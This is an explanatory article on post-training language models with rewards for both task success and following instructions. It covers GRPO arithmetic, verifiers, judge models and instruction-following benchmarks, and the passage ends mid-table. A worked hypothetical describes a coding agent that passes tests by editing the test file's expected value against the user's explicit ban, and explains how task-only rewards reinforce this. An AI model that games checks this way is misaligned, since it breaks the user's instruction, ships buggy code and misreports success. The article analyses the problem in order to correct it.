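# Rewarding instruction-following alongside task success in the post-training of language models

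## Rewards, instructions and checkers in post-training

Rewarding instruction-following alongside task success means training a language model with rewards for both completing a task and following the instructions that limit how it may do so. It is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Much of that work is now reinforcement learning, which usually rewards only the result, so a model that solves the problem while ignoring half of the user's request gets the same reward as one that follows all of it. The obvious fix is to reward following the instructions too. How well this works depends on how rewards change a model, so this section explains that first.

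### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

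Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. The objective is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but only the answer tokens count toward the loss. The model learns to answer prompts but sees no examples of what to avoid.

In preference training, each prompt comes with two answers, one of which a person or another language model has marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method in openly published recipes, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures both changes in probability against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method that ChatGPT made famous, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well with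 it.

The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. The model writes its own attempts, so nobody has to supply example answers. Something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When programs do the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Tülu 3* for the last stage of an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Their pipeline shows the usual proportions: about 940,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, about 350,000 preference pairs, and only some 30,000 prompts for RLVR. Their smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 76.2% of a set of grade-school math problems after supervised fine-tuning, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after RLVR.

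The balance has since moved toward reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 made RLVR popular in early 2025. By Lambert's figures, its reinforcement learning took only about 5% as many processor hours as its pretraining, and the share has grown since. Recipes in 2026 vary a good deal, but their common core is still supervised fine-tuning followed by heavy reinforcement learning. Some developers now train ten or more specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to imitate them all.

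### One step of reinforcement learning

A popular algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A single step starts with one prompt. The model produces a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts at the task; they differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. A checker then gives each rollout a reward, and the algorithm converts the rewards into group-relative advantages:

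advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout scored than the others for the same prompt. In the last part of the step, the training code updates the model. For each token in a rollout, it computes the parameter change that would make that token more likely in its place, then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift any probability. Many set-ups also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, although Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often drop this penalty in long runs.

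Proximal policy optimization, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which takes less compute.

Suppose four rollouts earn the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the two successful attempts a little more probable and the two failures a little less. Each update changes the model only slightly, so training repeats the cycle over many prompts, and some runs go over the same problems hundreds of times.

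If only one of the four rollouts had succeeded, the average reward would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success would have an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a success is reinforced more strongly when fewer rollouts in the group succeed.

If all four rollouts earn 1, the average is also 1 and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so the version of the formula in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a method for training on prompts with several constraints at once, adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The same happens when all four rollouts earn 0. In both cases, the rewards contribute nothing to the model's update. *RePO* (2025) identifies tasks that are too easy or too hard as typical cases. To avoid them, developers often filter their training problems beforehand, for instance by keeping only those that the starting model solves between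 20% and 80% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a score for following instructions. The score can train the model to follow an instruction only if some rollouts follow it and others break it. If all of them follow it, or all of them break it, the score adds no training signal of its own.

In the basic form of GRPO, a rollout receives a single reward at its end, and every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout with twenty sensible moves and one bad one succeeds, the update raises the probability of all twenty-one moves.

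### Tasks, constraints and their checkers

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) separates the task in a request, such as summarizing or creative writing, from any constraints the user attaches to it. In "summarize this report in at most 100 words", the summary is the task and the word limit is the constraint. A constraint limits either the form of the answer or the way the model may do the work. The finished product may not show whether the model followed a constraint of the second kind, such as "ask me before you delete anything".

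The task reward is the score for completing the task, such as giving a correct answer or writing a program that passes its tests. Many papers call it the outcome reward. An adherence reward is a score for following an explicit instruction, or a penalty for breaking one. A training run can use either reward alone or both together.

Something has to decide whether the model has earned them. A verifier is a program that decides by fixed rules. For the word limit it needs only a few lines:

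```
function at_most_100_words(answer):
    words = split answer at every space and line break
    if number of words <= 100:
        return 1
    else:
        return 0
```

Such a program takes almost no compute to run and returns the same result every time, which matters when training produces millions of answers. Whoever writes it still has to decide small details, such as what counts as a word. This version counts "well-known" as one word, and a dash with a space on either side as another. The program does not assess the summary itself, so an empty answer scores 1. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote similar Python functions for dozens of constraints, some fairly intricate, such as keeping a ratio of two declarative sentences to every question.

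A short program can't check whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old, or whether a reply to an angry customer avoids sounding defensive. For the many instructions like these, developers use a judge model, a language model that receives the instruction, the answer and grading directions, and returns a verdict that the training code turns into a number. Judge models can grade many more kinds of instructions than verifiers can, but Lambert cites research in which they graded inconsistently and favored their own answers over those of other models. As a precaution, developers commonly remove the randomness from the judge's output, which makes the verdicts more consistent but no more correct.

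Verifiers and judge models can each reward both task success and adherence to instructions. A verifier can compare a final number with the answer key (task) and count words (adherence). A judge model can grade an essay (task) and check whether it kept to the tone the user asked for (adherence).

### A coding agent and its tests

An agent is a language model that uses tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and uses the output to decide what to do next. Lambert describes the usual way to train one with reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a single reward after a whole sequence of actions and observations. For programming tasks, a natural verifier is a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results on known inputs. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial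 credit.

In a hypothetical case, a user gives an agent the code for an online shop and writes, "Make the failing tests pass. Do not edit the test files." One test expects a 10% discount on a $50 order to give $45, but the code mistakenly applies the discount twice and returns $40.50. The agent can make the test pass by finding and removing the duplicate line. It can also change the expected value in the test file from 45 to 40.50, which takes one edit and doesn't require understanding the code.

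Here are four rollouts on this task, with a reward that depends only on the tests.

| Rollout | What the agent does | Test files | Tests | Task reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Removes the duplicate discount | Unchanged | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| B | Rewrites the discount code and introduces a new error | Unchanged | Fail | 0 | −1 |
| C | Runs out of time while reading the code | Unchanged | Fail | 0 | −1 |
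| D | Changes the expected value in the test | Edited | Pass | 1 | +1 |

The rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 1, and the advantages are also unchanged. Rollout A is what the user wanted, while rollout D breaks the user's only rule and leaves the shop undercharging its customers. The update reinforces A and D equally. It also makes B and C less likely, though both followed the instruction and failed honestly.

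D may even be reinforced more strongly than A. The original form of GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length, so when advantages are equal, each token in a shorter rollout gets a larger update. Changing one number in a test is likely to take fewer tokens than tracking down a bug.

Deleting the sentence "Do not edit the test files" from the prompt would not change any of the numbers in the table, because the rewards for these four rollouts do not depend on that instruction. This is the simplest case of outcome pressure, in which a task reward pushes the model toward breaking an instruction when breaking it raises the chance of success.

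An adherence reward is easy to build for this instruction. A verifier can compare the test files before and after the agent's work, byte by byte. If the training code gives a reward of 1 only when the tests pass and the files are unchanged, the four rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Rollout D's advantage falls from +1 to about −0.58 and A's rises to about +1.73, so training on this task now favors the rollout that followed the instruction.

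After training has penalized many edits to test files, a user may give an instruction that nobody has written a checker for, such as installing no new packages or leaving the customer database alone, and breaking it would make the task easier. A model that learned to do what users ask even when that makes the task harder could have earned the same rewards in training as a model that learned only to leave test files alone. The two models can't be distinguished by their training scores, and the difference between them matters most on instructions that no checker covers. Does scoring the instruction as well as the task teach a model to follow instructions in general under outcome pressure, or only the instructions that are scored?

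## How a task reward can work against an instruction

In the online-shop example, the task reward pushed the model toward editing the tests. The strength of that push depends on how much violating the instruction improves the chance of success.

### Outcome pressure

Take one task, one instruction and one model at a given point in its training. Let p_c be the chance that a rollout succeeds when it complies with the instruction, and p_v the chance that it succeeds when it violates the instruction. Then:

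outcome pressure = p_v − p_c

Three of the four rollouts in the example left the test files alone, and one of those three passed the tests, so p_c is about 0.33. The only rollout that edited a test passed, so p_v is 1 and the outcome pressure is about 0.67. Four rollouts are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how the pressure enters training. If a share c of the group complies, the average advantages under GRPO are:

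violating rollouts: c × (p_v − p_c) ÷ standard deviation

complying rollouts: −(1 − c) × (p_v − p_c) ÷ standard deviation

With c at 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the violating rollout gets an advantage of +1 and the complying rollouts average −0.33. The update still reinforces the honest fix, but it makes compliance less likely overall.

If every rollout complies, c is 1 and the push toward violations disappears, because the group contains no violation to reinforce. A model that never edits test files will not learn to do so from this reward. But if one rollout in a large group edits a test and passes, its advantage is high because such rollouts are rare.

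Instructions fall into three cases, shown here with invented success rates for the coding agent.

| Instruction | p_c | p_v | Outcome pressure | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write your summary of the changes in lowercase" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Outcome-neutral |
| "Do not edit the test files" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Costly |
| "Do not edit the test files", when a test file lacks a closing bracket and cannot run | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Incompatible with success |

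The tests do not depend on the summary, so the task reward neither encourages nor discourages lowercase. With the instruction that makes the task harder, the agent can still succeed while complying, but does so less often. With the broken test file, a compliant agent can only stop and report the problem, which gets no reward, so only rollouts that break the rule are rewarded. Researchers build impossible tasks like this on purpose, and a later section covers the results.

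Outcome pressure can also be negative, meaning that the task reward favors following the instruction. An agent that obeys "run the tests before you finish" will catch more of its own mistakes, so it learns to follow that instruction from the task reward alone.

The same instruction can fall into different cases depending on the model and the tasks. If the model gets better at debugging and p_c rises from 0.3 to 0.88, the ban on editing tests has almost no effect on the task reward. On a harder set of bugs, the ban lowers the reward again.

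### Other reasons for broken instructions

A model may break an instruction because it is unable to follow it. If a user asks for exactly 400 words and the model cannot keep count, it will miss the target whatever the reward. More attempts help distinguish inability from bad luck, because a model that complies once in 32 tries can follow the instruction at least sometimes.

Forgetting is another cause. All of a model's habits depend on the same parameters, so training on one kind of task can weaken a habit that no reward supports, even if keeping the habit would not have hurt performance on the task. One example is *TUDUM* (2026), a project that trained Qwen3.5-27B to reason in Turkish. The original model scored 88.6% on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with simple constraints that a program can check, but only 72.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on math alone then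 raised the score to at most 75.7%. The supervised fine-tuning had no task reward, so pressure to earn one cannot explain the large drop. Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports a sharp fall in chat performance when math training followed chat training.

Finally, the instruction may be ambiguous. For example, "Do not edit the test files" does not specify whether a data file that the tests load counts as a test file, so an agent that edits the data file breaks the rule under only one of the two readings.

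These causes call for different remedies. An ambiguous instruction needs better wording. A forgotten habit may need only a little training to maintain, since nothing in the task works against it. When outcome pressure causes the violation, the reward for following the instruction has to exceed the additional task reward the model gets by violating it.

### What happens when training rewards only math

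The best-known evidence that task rewards harm instruction-following comes from math. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 math problems with added constraints, ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Each prompt has one to three of 15 basic constraints, which cover length, language and keywords, format, and fixed openings or endings. Python programs check all the constraints. The main adherence score is the share of answers that follow every constraint in the prompt.

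Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models, and none did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed all the constraints in 50.7% of its answers. But those models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so the researchers also trained four small models.

The training experiments used about 40,000 math problems from the public DeepScaler dataset. Supervised fine-tuning used 18,000 long solutions written by a stronger model, QwQ-32B, after filtering out those that were incorrect or too long. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer. One variant added 0.1 to the reward if the output contained the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. This format reward was unrelated to the constraints in MathIF.

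The table gives adherence on MathIF first, then average accuracy on math benchmarks, both in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then RL | RL only | RL only, with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 / 1.2 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 12.5 | 9.5 / 14.6 | 11.0 / 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 / 13.6 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 10.5 / 28.4 | 14.5 / 24.8 |
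| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 / 18.9 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.3 / 24.9 | 7.6 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 / 20.7 | 8.1 / 29.1 | 8.6 / 40.7 | 7.9 / 32.6 | 7.9 / 32.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved math performance in every case, often by a lot, but instruction-following mostly got worse. Fu and colleagues describe the decline as slight but consistent, and conclude that there is a trade-off between reasoning ability and instruction-following.

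The results support a weaker conclusion, because reinforcement learning alone produced only small drops in three of the four models. Those three started near 10% adherence, where the standard error on 420 prompts is about 1.5 points, or six prompts. After training, they followed the instruction on two, four and eight fewer prompts. Qwen2.5-7B followed it on 23 fewer, a more convincing drop, but its adherence fell even further with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning changed adherence by less than one point in all four models.

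In later experiments, too, reinforcement learning for reasoning changed adherence little. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a reward for correct math answers and tested it on 290 MathIF prompts, with 16 rollouts each. Correctness rose from 35.9% to 47.2%, while adherence stayed at about 25%. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, fell from 62.4% to 59.8% on IFEval after reinforcement learning for reasoning with tool calls.

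An average can hide a change that matters for later training, though. In another experiment by Wei and colleagues, math training raised the same base model's average success on IFEval by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded fell by 9.8 points. The attempts now all succeeded or all failed on more prompts, so in later training they would receive different adherence rewards on fewer prompts. Wei and colleagues made only one training run per setting, but they saw the same pattern in a second model and on a second benchmark.

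### Which cause does the math result show?

MathIF probably does not demonstrate outcome pressure. The added constraints were in the test prompts, while training used ordinary math problems, so no training rollout could earn a reward by breaking one of those constraints.

Most of the constraints also have little effect on whether an answer is correct. Ending with "Any other questions?", for example, does not change the arithmetic. Some may make the problem harder to solve, such as a tight word limit or a language the model reasons in poorly, and most of the 23 models solved fewer problems when the prompts contained constraints. Qwen3-32B fell from 72.6% to 70.0%, and the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 52.9% to 31.7%. These drops are evidence that constraints can make a task harder, but they do not measure outcome pressure, which is a comparison between compliant and violating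 answers to the same prompt.

Fu and colleagues come closer to that comparison by sorting answers by correctness and compliance with the constraints. In the four models they show, answers that are both correct and compliant are rarer than answers that are only one. They interpret this as models sacrificing one goal for the other, but the same pattern would appear without any conflict between the goals. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the four, is correct 31.7% of the time and compliant 17.1%. If the two were unrelated, 5% of its answers would be both, 26% only correct and 12% only compliant.

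Wei and colleagues report that 9.4% of answers were both correct and compliant before math training and 11.8% after it, which allows a rough estimate of the outcome pressure. Before training, 38% of compliant answers were correct, compared with 35% of violating ones. After training, both figures were 47%. By this estimate, the outcome pressure was about zero. However, the estimate pools all the problems, and Fu and colleagues found that models follow constraints more often on easy problems. Because models also solve easy problems more often, this raises the success rate of compliant answers and could hide some pressure on individual problems.

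A better explanation for much of the lost adherence is that long reasoning makes models lose track of the constraint. Fu and colleagues trained one model with the same math reward but different limits on answer length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, adherence rose from 17.1% to 19.1%; with about 8,000, it fell to 14.3%. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, with no further training, Qwen3-32B's adherence rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so it had been able to comply in many of the cases where it failed. Its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, which suggests that complying does make correct answers somewhat less likely.

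In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect without changing the models' training. They asked 14 ordinary models to reason step by step before answering, and 13 did worse on IFEval. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. When the models reasoned, their attention scores, which indicate how much each earlier token influences the next one, were lower for the words that stated the constraint. In individual cases, reasoning helped with formats such as valid JSON but often led models to exceed word limits or add unrequested explanations.

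A task reward can work against an instruction indirectly. Long reasoning earns more reward on math but makes some models neglect constraints, even though the neglect itself earns nothing. This side effect is avoidable, and two results don't fit a fixed trade-off between reasoning and following instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a recipe that includes direct training on instructions, reports higher instruction-following scores with reasoning than without it. *Rufus-Air* (2026) got larger gains from instruction training when the model had already been through reinforcement learning for reasoning.

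A direct test for outcome pressure would put two kinds of instructions into the training prompts: those that make the task reward harder to earn and those that don't affect it. Both kinds would have the same task reward and no reward for adherence. If violations rose only for the first kind, forgetting and long reasoning would be poor explanations, since both should also increase violations of the second.

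### Measuring success and adherence separately

A success rate counts a task as solved whether the agent fixed the code honestly or edited the tests. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success", from earlier work, for a completed task that hides violations. An adherence rate alone is also inadequate, because it counts an agent as compliant if it runs out of time while reading the code and never edits the test files.

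Separate averages for task success and instruction-following are better than a combined one, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends at least a separate instruction-following evaluation whenever the reward has no instruction component. To estimate outcome pressure, researchers also need to know whether each rollout succeeded and whether it followed the instruction. Otherwise they can't tell whether the violations occurred in successful rollouts or failed ones.

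Adherence is harder to measure in coding agents because their instructions come from many places. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 217 coding tasks whose rules come from the user, the system prompt, project files, tool descriptions and other sources. Each task has 33 yes-or-no checks on average. Three judge models read the full record of the agent's work and decide which checks it passed.

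Ding and colleagues tested eight models, all from around late 2025. The models passed between 79.8% and 85.6% of the checks, but passed every check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of the tasks. Much of this gap comes from requiring every check on a long list to pass, though Ding and colleagues attribute it to fragility over long tasks. If an agent passed each check with a probability of 85.6%, independently of the others, it would complete a list of 33 only about 0.6% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed every check in 28.1% of the tasks, so its failures must cluster in some tasks. Judge errors also lower the whole-task figure, because one mistaken "no" fails the task. On a sample of about 200 checks, the judge agreed with human experts 81.5% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 91% of the time.

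Still, the whole-task figure matters to a user who needs every rule kept. Agents' inability to follow the rules explains only some of the failures. When Ding and colleagues told agents which checks they had failed and let them try again, the share of fully compliant tasks rose from 21.4% to 38.2% for ChatGLM-4.6 and from 38.4% to 45.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

OctoBench does not measure outcome pressure. Every task can be completed without breaking its rules. About 79% of the checks concern formats, styles and policies, and most of the rest concern the coding work. The whole-task figure therefore mixes adherence with task success, and cannot be used to tell whether agents that broke a rule were more likely to produce working code.

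### Following a rule or acting that way anyway

Even perfect compliance may be weak evidence that an instruction had any effect. An agent that wouldn't edit test files anyway will comply with a ban on editing them. One way to check for an effect is to run the task again without the instruction.

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, applied this idea to coding agents. They collected 642 narrow rules, such as a ban on leaving generated cache files behind, and ran nine models on tasks with the relevant rule withheld. If at least five models behaved the same way, that behavior counted as the default. A rule that demands something else is labeled "against-prior". The runs determined the labels for 287 rules, and the other labels come from earlier human judgments or have no traceable origin.

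They then tested 12 models, all available by July 2026, on 60 coding tasks, three times each, and scored 256 of the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall accuracy, 85.9%, but scored only 78.6% on against-prior rules. Every model did worse on those rules than overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points (5.8 on average). The overall score includes the against-prior rules, which supplied about half of the verdicts, so the average gap between them and the other rules is about twice as large, roughly 12 points.

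The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. A judge model took part in 87% of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues had another model judge a small sample, the two judges agreed on only 62% of the cases where both gave a clear verdict. But the gap also appeared for all 12 models on the rules that programs could check without a judge model, where it averaged 13.1 points.

A study outside coding supports the same conclusion. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared two versions of an agent that helps people reflect and found that an instruction included in only one version's prompt made no difference to the agent's behavior.

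A rule can go against a model's default without making the task harder. A one-line limit on the final report may oppose a strong habit of writing long summaries, yet leave the chance of passing the tests unchanged. The ban on editing tests may match the default on easy bugs but lower the chance of passing on hard ones. Harness-IF measures the resistance that comes from habit, which may differ from the resistance that comes from a task reward.

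An adherence reward adds no training signal for a rule that the model already follows in every rollout, so choosing which constraints to reward matters as much as checking them accurately.

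## Rewarding constraints that a program can check

Constraints that a program can check are the easiest to reward, and open training recipes have rewarded them since 2024. The first attempt barely changed how well models followed instructions. Later attempts had a much larger effect, mostly after researchers widened the range of constraints and put several in each prompt.

### Tülu 3 and the IFEval constraints

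The first RLVR recipe took its constraints from IFEval, the benchmark of 541 prompts described earlier. IFEval has only 25 constraint templates, such as "at most N sentences", which are filled in with different values. Each prompt has up to three constraints, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. The score has a stricter and a looser version. The looser version first removes things like an introductory line, so that an otherwise correct answer doesn't fail because of its greeting.

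For Tülu 3, released in November 2024, Lambert and colleagues created 14,973 prompts by attaching constraints from these templates to random requests from an older fine-tuning dataset. Each template had its own verifier. They combined these prompts with 7,473 grade-school and 7,500 competition math problems, so exactly half of the training prompts had constraints.

The reward rule was the same for every prompt:

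reward = 10 if the verifier accepts the answer, 0 if it does not

The verifier checked the final answer on a math prompt and the constraint on a constraint prompt. The researchers chose the reward of 10 from pilot experiments and did not tune it further. They trained with proximal policy optimization and subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its starting point. An answer cut off by the length limit lost 10 points. Because the training code rescales the advantages afterward, the size of the reward matters mainly relative to these two penalties.

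A correct solution and a compliant answer earned equal rewards, but no prompt offered both. The math problems had no added constraints, and nothing checked the quality of answers to constraint prompts. Although the task and adherence rewards updated the same parameters in one training run, the model never had to choose between a correct answer and following an instruction in the same rollout.

The gain in adherence was small. The 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score went from 81.1% to 82.4% in this stage, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 82.6% to 83.2%. For the smaller model, that is about seven more prompts out of 541, which is less than the standard error of about nine prompts. Lambert and colleagues also picked the smaller model's final checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) by its scores on competition math and IFEval, which tends to inflate both scores. Some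 of their other runs reached 84.8% on IFEval, so the reward could push adherence somewhat higher, but those runs did worse on other benchmarks and the researchers chose not to accept that tradeoff.

### More kinds of constraint, several at a time

By mid-2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that these models had learned little beyond the benchmark's 25 constraint templates. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts, each with one or two of 58 new constraints. The requests came from real conversations with chatbots, and human annotators checked that each constraint made sense for its request. Some of the constraints are useful, such as keeping the word count between two limits, while others are more like puzzles, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among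 the leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

Their training method, IF-RLVR, adds 29 new training constraints to the 25 from IFEval, each with a verifier. Examples include using a given letter exactly N times and never repeating a word. The researchers built a training prompt in four steps:

1. Take a random request from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data.
2. Choose at least one constraint, and up to a maximum that they varied between one and six.
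3. Look up the chosen constraints in a dictionary of conflicts, so that no prompt asks for, say, all capitals and all lowercase.
4. Fill in the numbers and keywords, often from a wider range than IFEval uses.

Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), their released set contains 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each.

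Training uses GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt. The reward for a rollout is a sum over the constraints in its prompt:

reward = Σ (verifier result × multiplier × weight)

The verifier result is 1 if the answer meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. The other two factors can make one constraint count for more than another. If both are 1, the reward is the number of constraints the answer meets.

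Suppose a user asks for a houseplant recommendation for a dark room and wants the response to have at least 80 words, the word "light" exactly twice, and no exclamation marks. The table shows four rollouts. The last two columns show the results under a different rule, which gives a reward of 1 for meeting all three constraints and 0 otherwise.

| Rollout | At least 80 words | "Light" twice | No exclamation marks | Summed reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
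|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

The ban on exclamation marks has no effect on the advantages, because every rollout obeyed it. B and C earn exactly the average summed reward, so they contribute nothing to the update. If the constraint on "light" had a weight of 2, the rewards would be 4, 2, 3 and 1, and training would favor C (+0.45) over B (−0.45).

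All-or-nothing and summed rewards differ most on hard prompts. If a model meets each of five constraints half the time, independently, only about 3% of its rollouts meet all five. About 60% of groups of 16 would then contain no fully compliant rollout, and the model would learn nothing from those groups under an all-or-nothing reward. A summed reward still scores a rollout that meets four constraints higher than one that meets two. But it also reinforces answers that break an instruction, if they break fewer than the rest of the group.

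Dividing the sum by the number of constraints gives a fraction but doesn't change the advantages in the table, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Some newer recipes don't divide by the standard deviation, so a plain sum would give prompts with five constraints larger updates than prompts with one. A fraction or an all-or-nothing reward is safer in those recipes.

Neither rule checks the recommendation itself, so an answer that recommends a plant needing full sun could earn all three points. IF-RLVR did lower the general quality of answers, as a later section covers.

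### What IF-RLVR achieved

In the main result, a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to 44.6% on IFBench. The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 45.9%, but its tables list that score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 44.6% for the Tülu 3 model, so the introduction probably uses the wrong entry.

The "before" scores are for the finished Tülu 3, which had already been trained with its original reinforcement learning recipe. IF-RLVR started one stage earlier, from the DPO model, which scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench. From that same starting point, the original recipe added 1.3 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench, while IF-RLVR added 11.1 and 19.1. IF-RLVR's gain on IFBench is about 57 of 300 prompts, far more than chance would produce. The two recipes differ in their algorithm, their constraints, the number of constraints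 per prompt and the share of math, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested some of these choices separately and found that training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though neither benchmark has more than three. The gains on IFBench varied by type of constraint. Success on constraints about individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, and on formatting from 35.2% to 64.3%, but on counting only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

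Part of the IFBench gain may come from overlap between the training and test constraints. Both lists include placing a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Both also include a palindrome constraint, which requires one palindrome in training and ten in the test. Most of the 58 test constraints have no close match in the training list, but the benchmark is a little less new to the trained model than its description suggests.

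Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning was necessary, since the same verifiers can pick out good and bad answers for DPO. The researchers collected answers from five existing models and paired answers that met every constraint with answers that broke at least one. They trained with either DPO or GRPO on the same 31,751 prompts. When training started from the DPO model, further DPO gave 79.7% on IFEval and GRPO gave 89.7%. When it started from the model before any preference training, the scores were 76.9% and 85.8%.

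GRPO's advantage nearly disappears on IFBench. It scored 30.6% against 29.3% for DPO from the first starting point, a difference of four prompts, and 28.6% against 25.2% from the second, a difference of ten. Together, the results are good evidence that GRPO is better for constraints like those in training, but weak evidence that it is better for new ones. The 44.6% in the headline result came from the same algorithm and starting model as the 30.6%, so something else about the final run, such as its choice of prompts, must account for the 14-point difference.

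DPO is also limited in practice because it needs an answer that gets everything right, and the five models produced one on only 6% to 26% of the prompts. Of those fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% to prompts with five. GRPO with a summed reward can learn from a hard prompt before any model has fully solved it.

The researchers also applied IF-RLVR directly to base models.

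| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

The base models ended slightly lower on IFEval but two to ten points higher on IFBench. During training, they were also prompted to reason before answering and could write up to 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning for the higher IFBench scores, which is plausible, but its effect can't be separated in the table from the effect of starting with a base model. These models are also not ready to use. The trained Qwen base model solved only 15.3% of grade-school math problems,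 against 83.2% for the model that started from Tülu 3.

If the reasoning did help, this does not contradict the earlier finding that reasoning can make models neglect constraints, because here, unlike in those experiments, the model received less reward when it lost track of a constraint.

All the main runs used single requests. In a separate test, the constraint came later in the conversation, in a request to rewrite an earlier answer. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture of both formats raised its IFBench score on single requests from 45.9% to 54.8% but lowered its IFEval score from 89.1% to 86.6%.

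### One training run or separate stages

Developers have to combine training on constraints, such as word counts, with training on other tasks, because a model that can only satisfy constraints is of little use. Some mix the constraint prompts with other prompts in one large run, and others train on constraints in a separate stage.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented mixed training run. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with a "Think" version that reasons before answering and an "Instruct" version that answers directly. Both versions were trained on four kinds of prompts at once.

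| Kind of prompt | Think | Instruct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) | 1 if the answer meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
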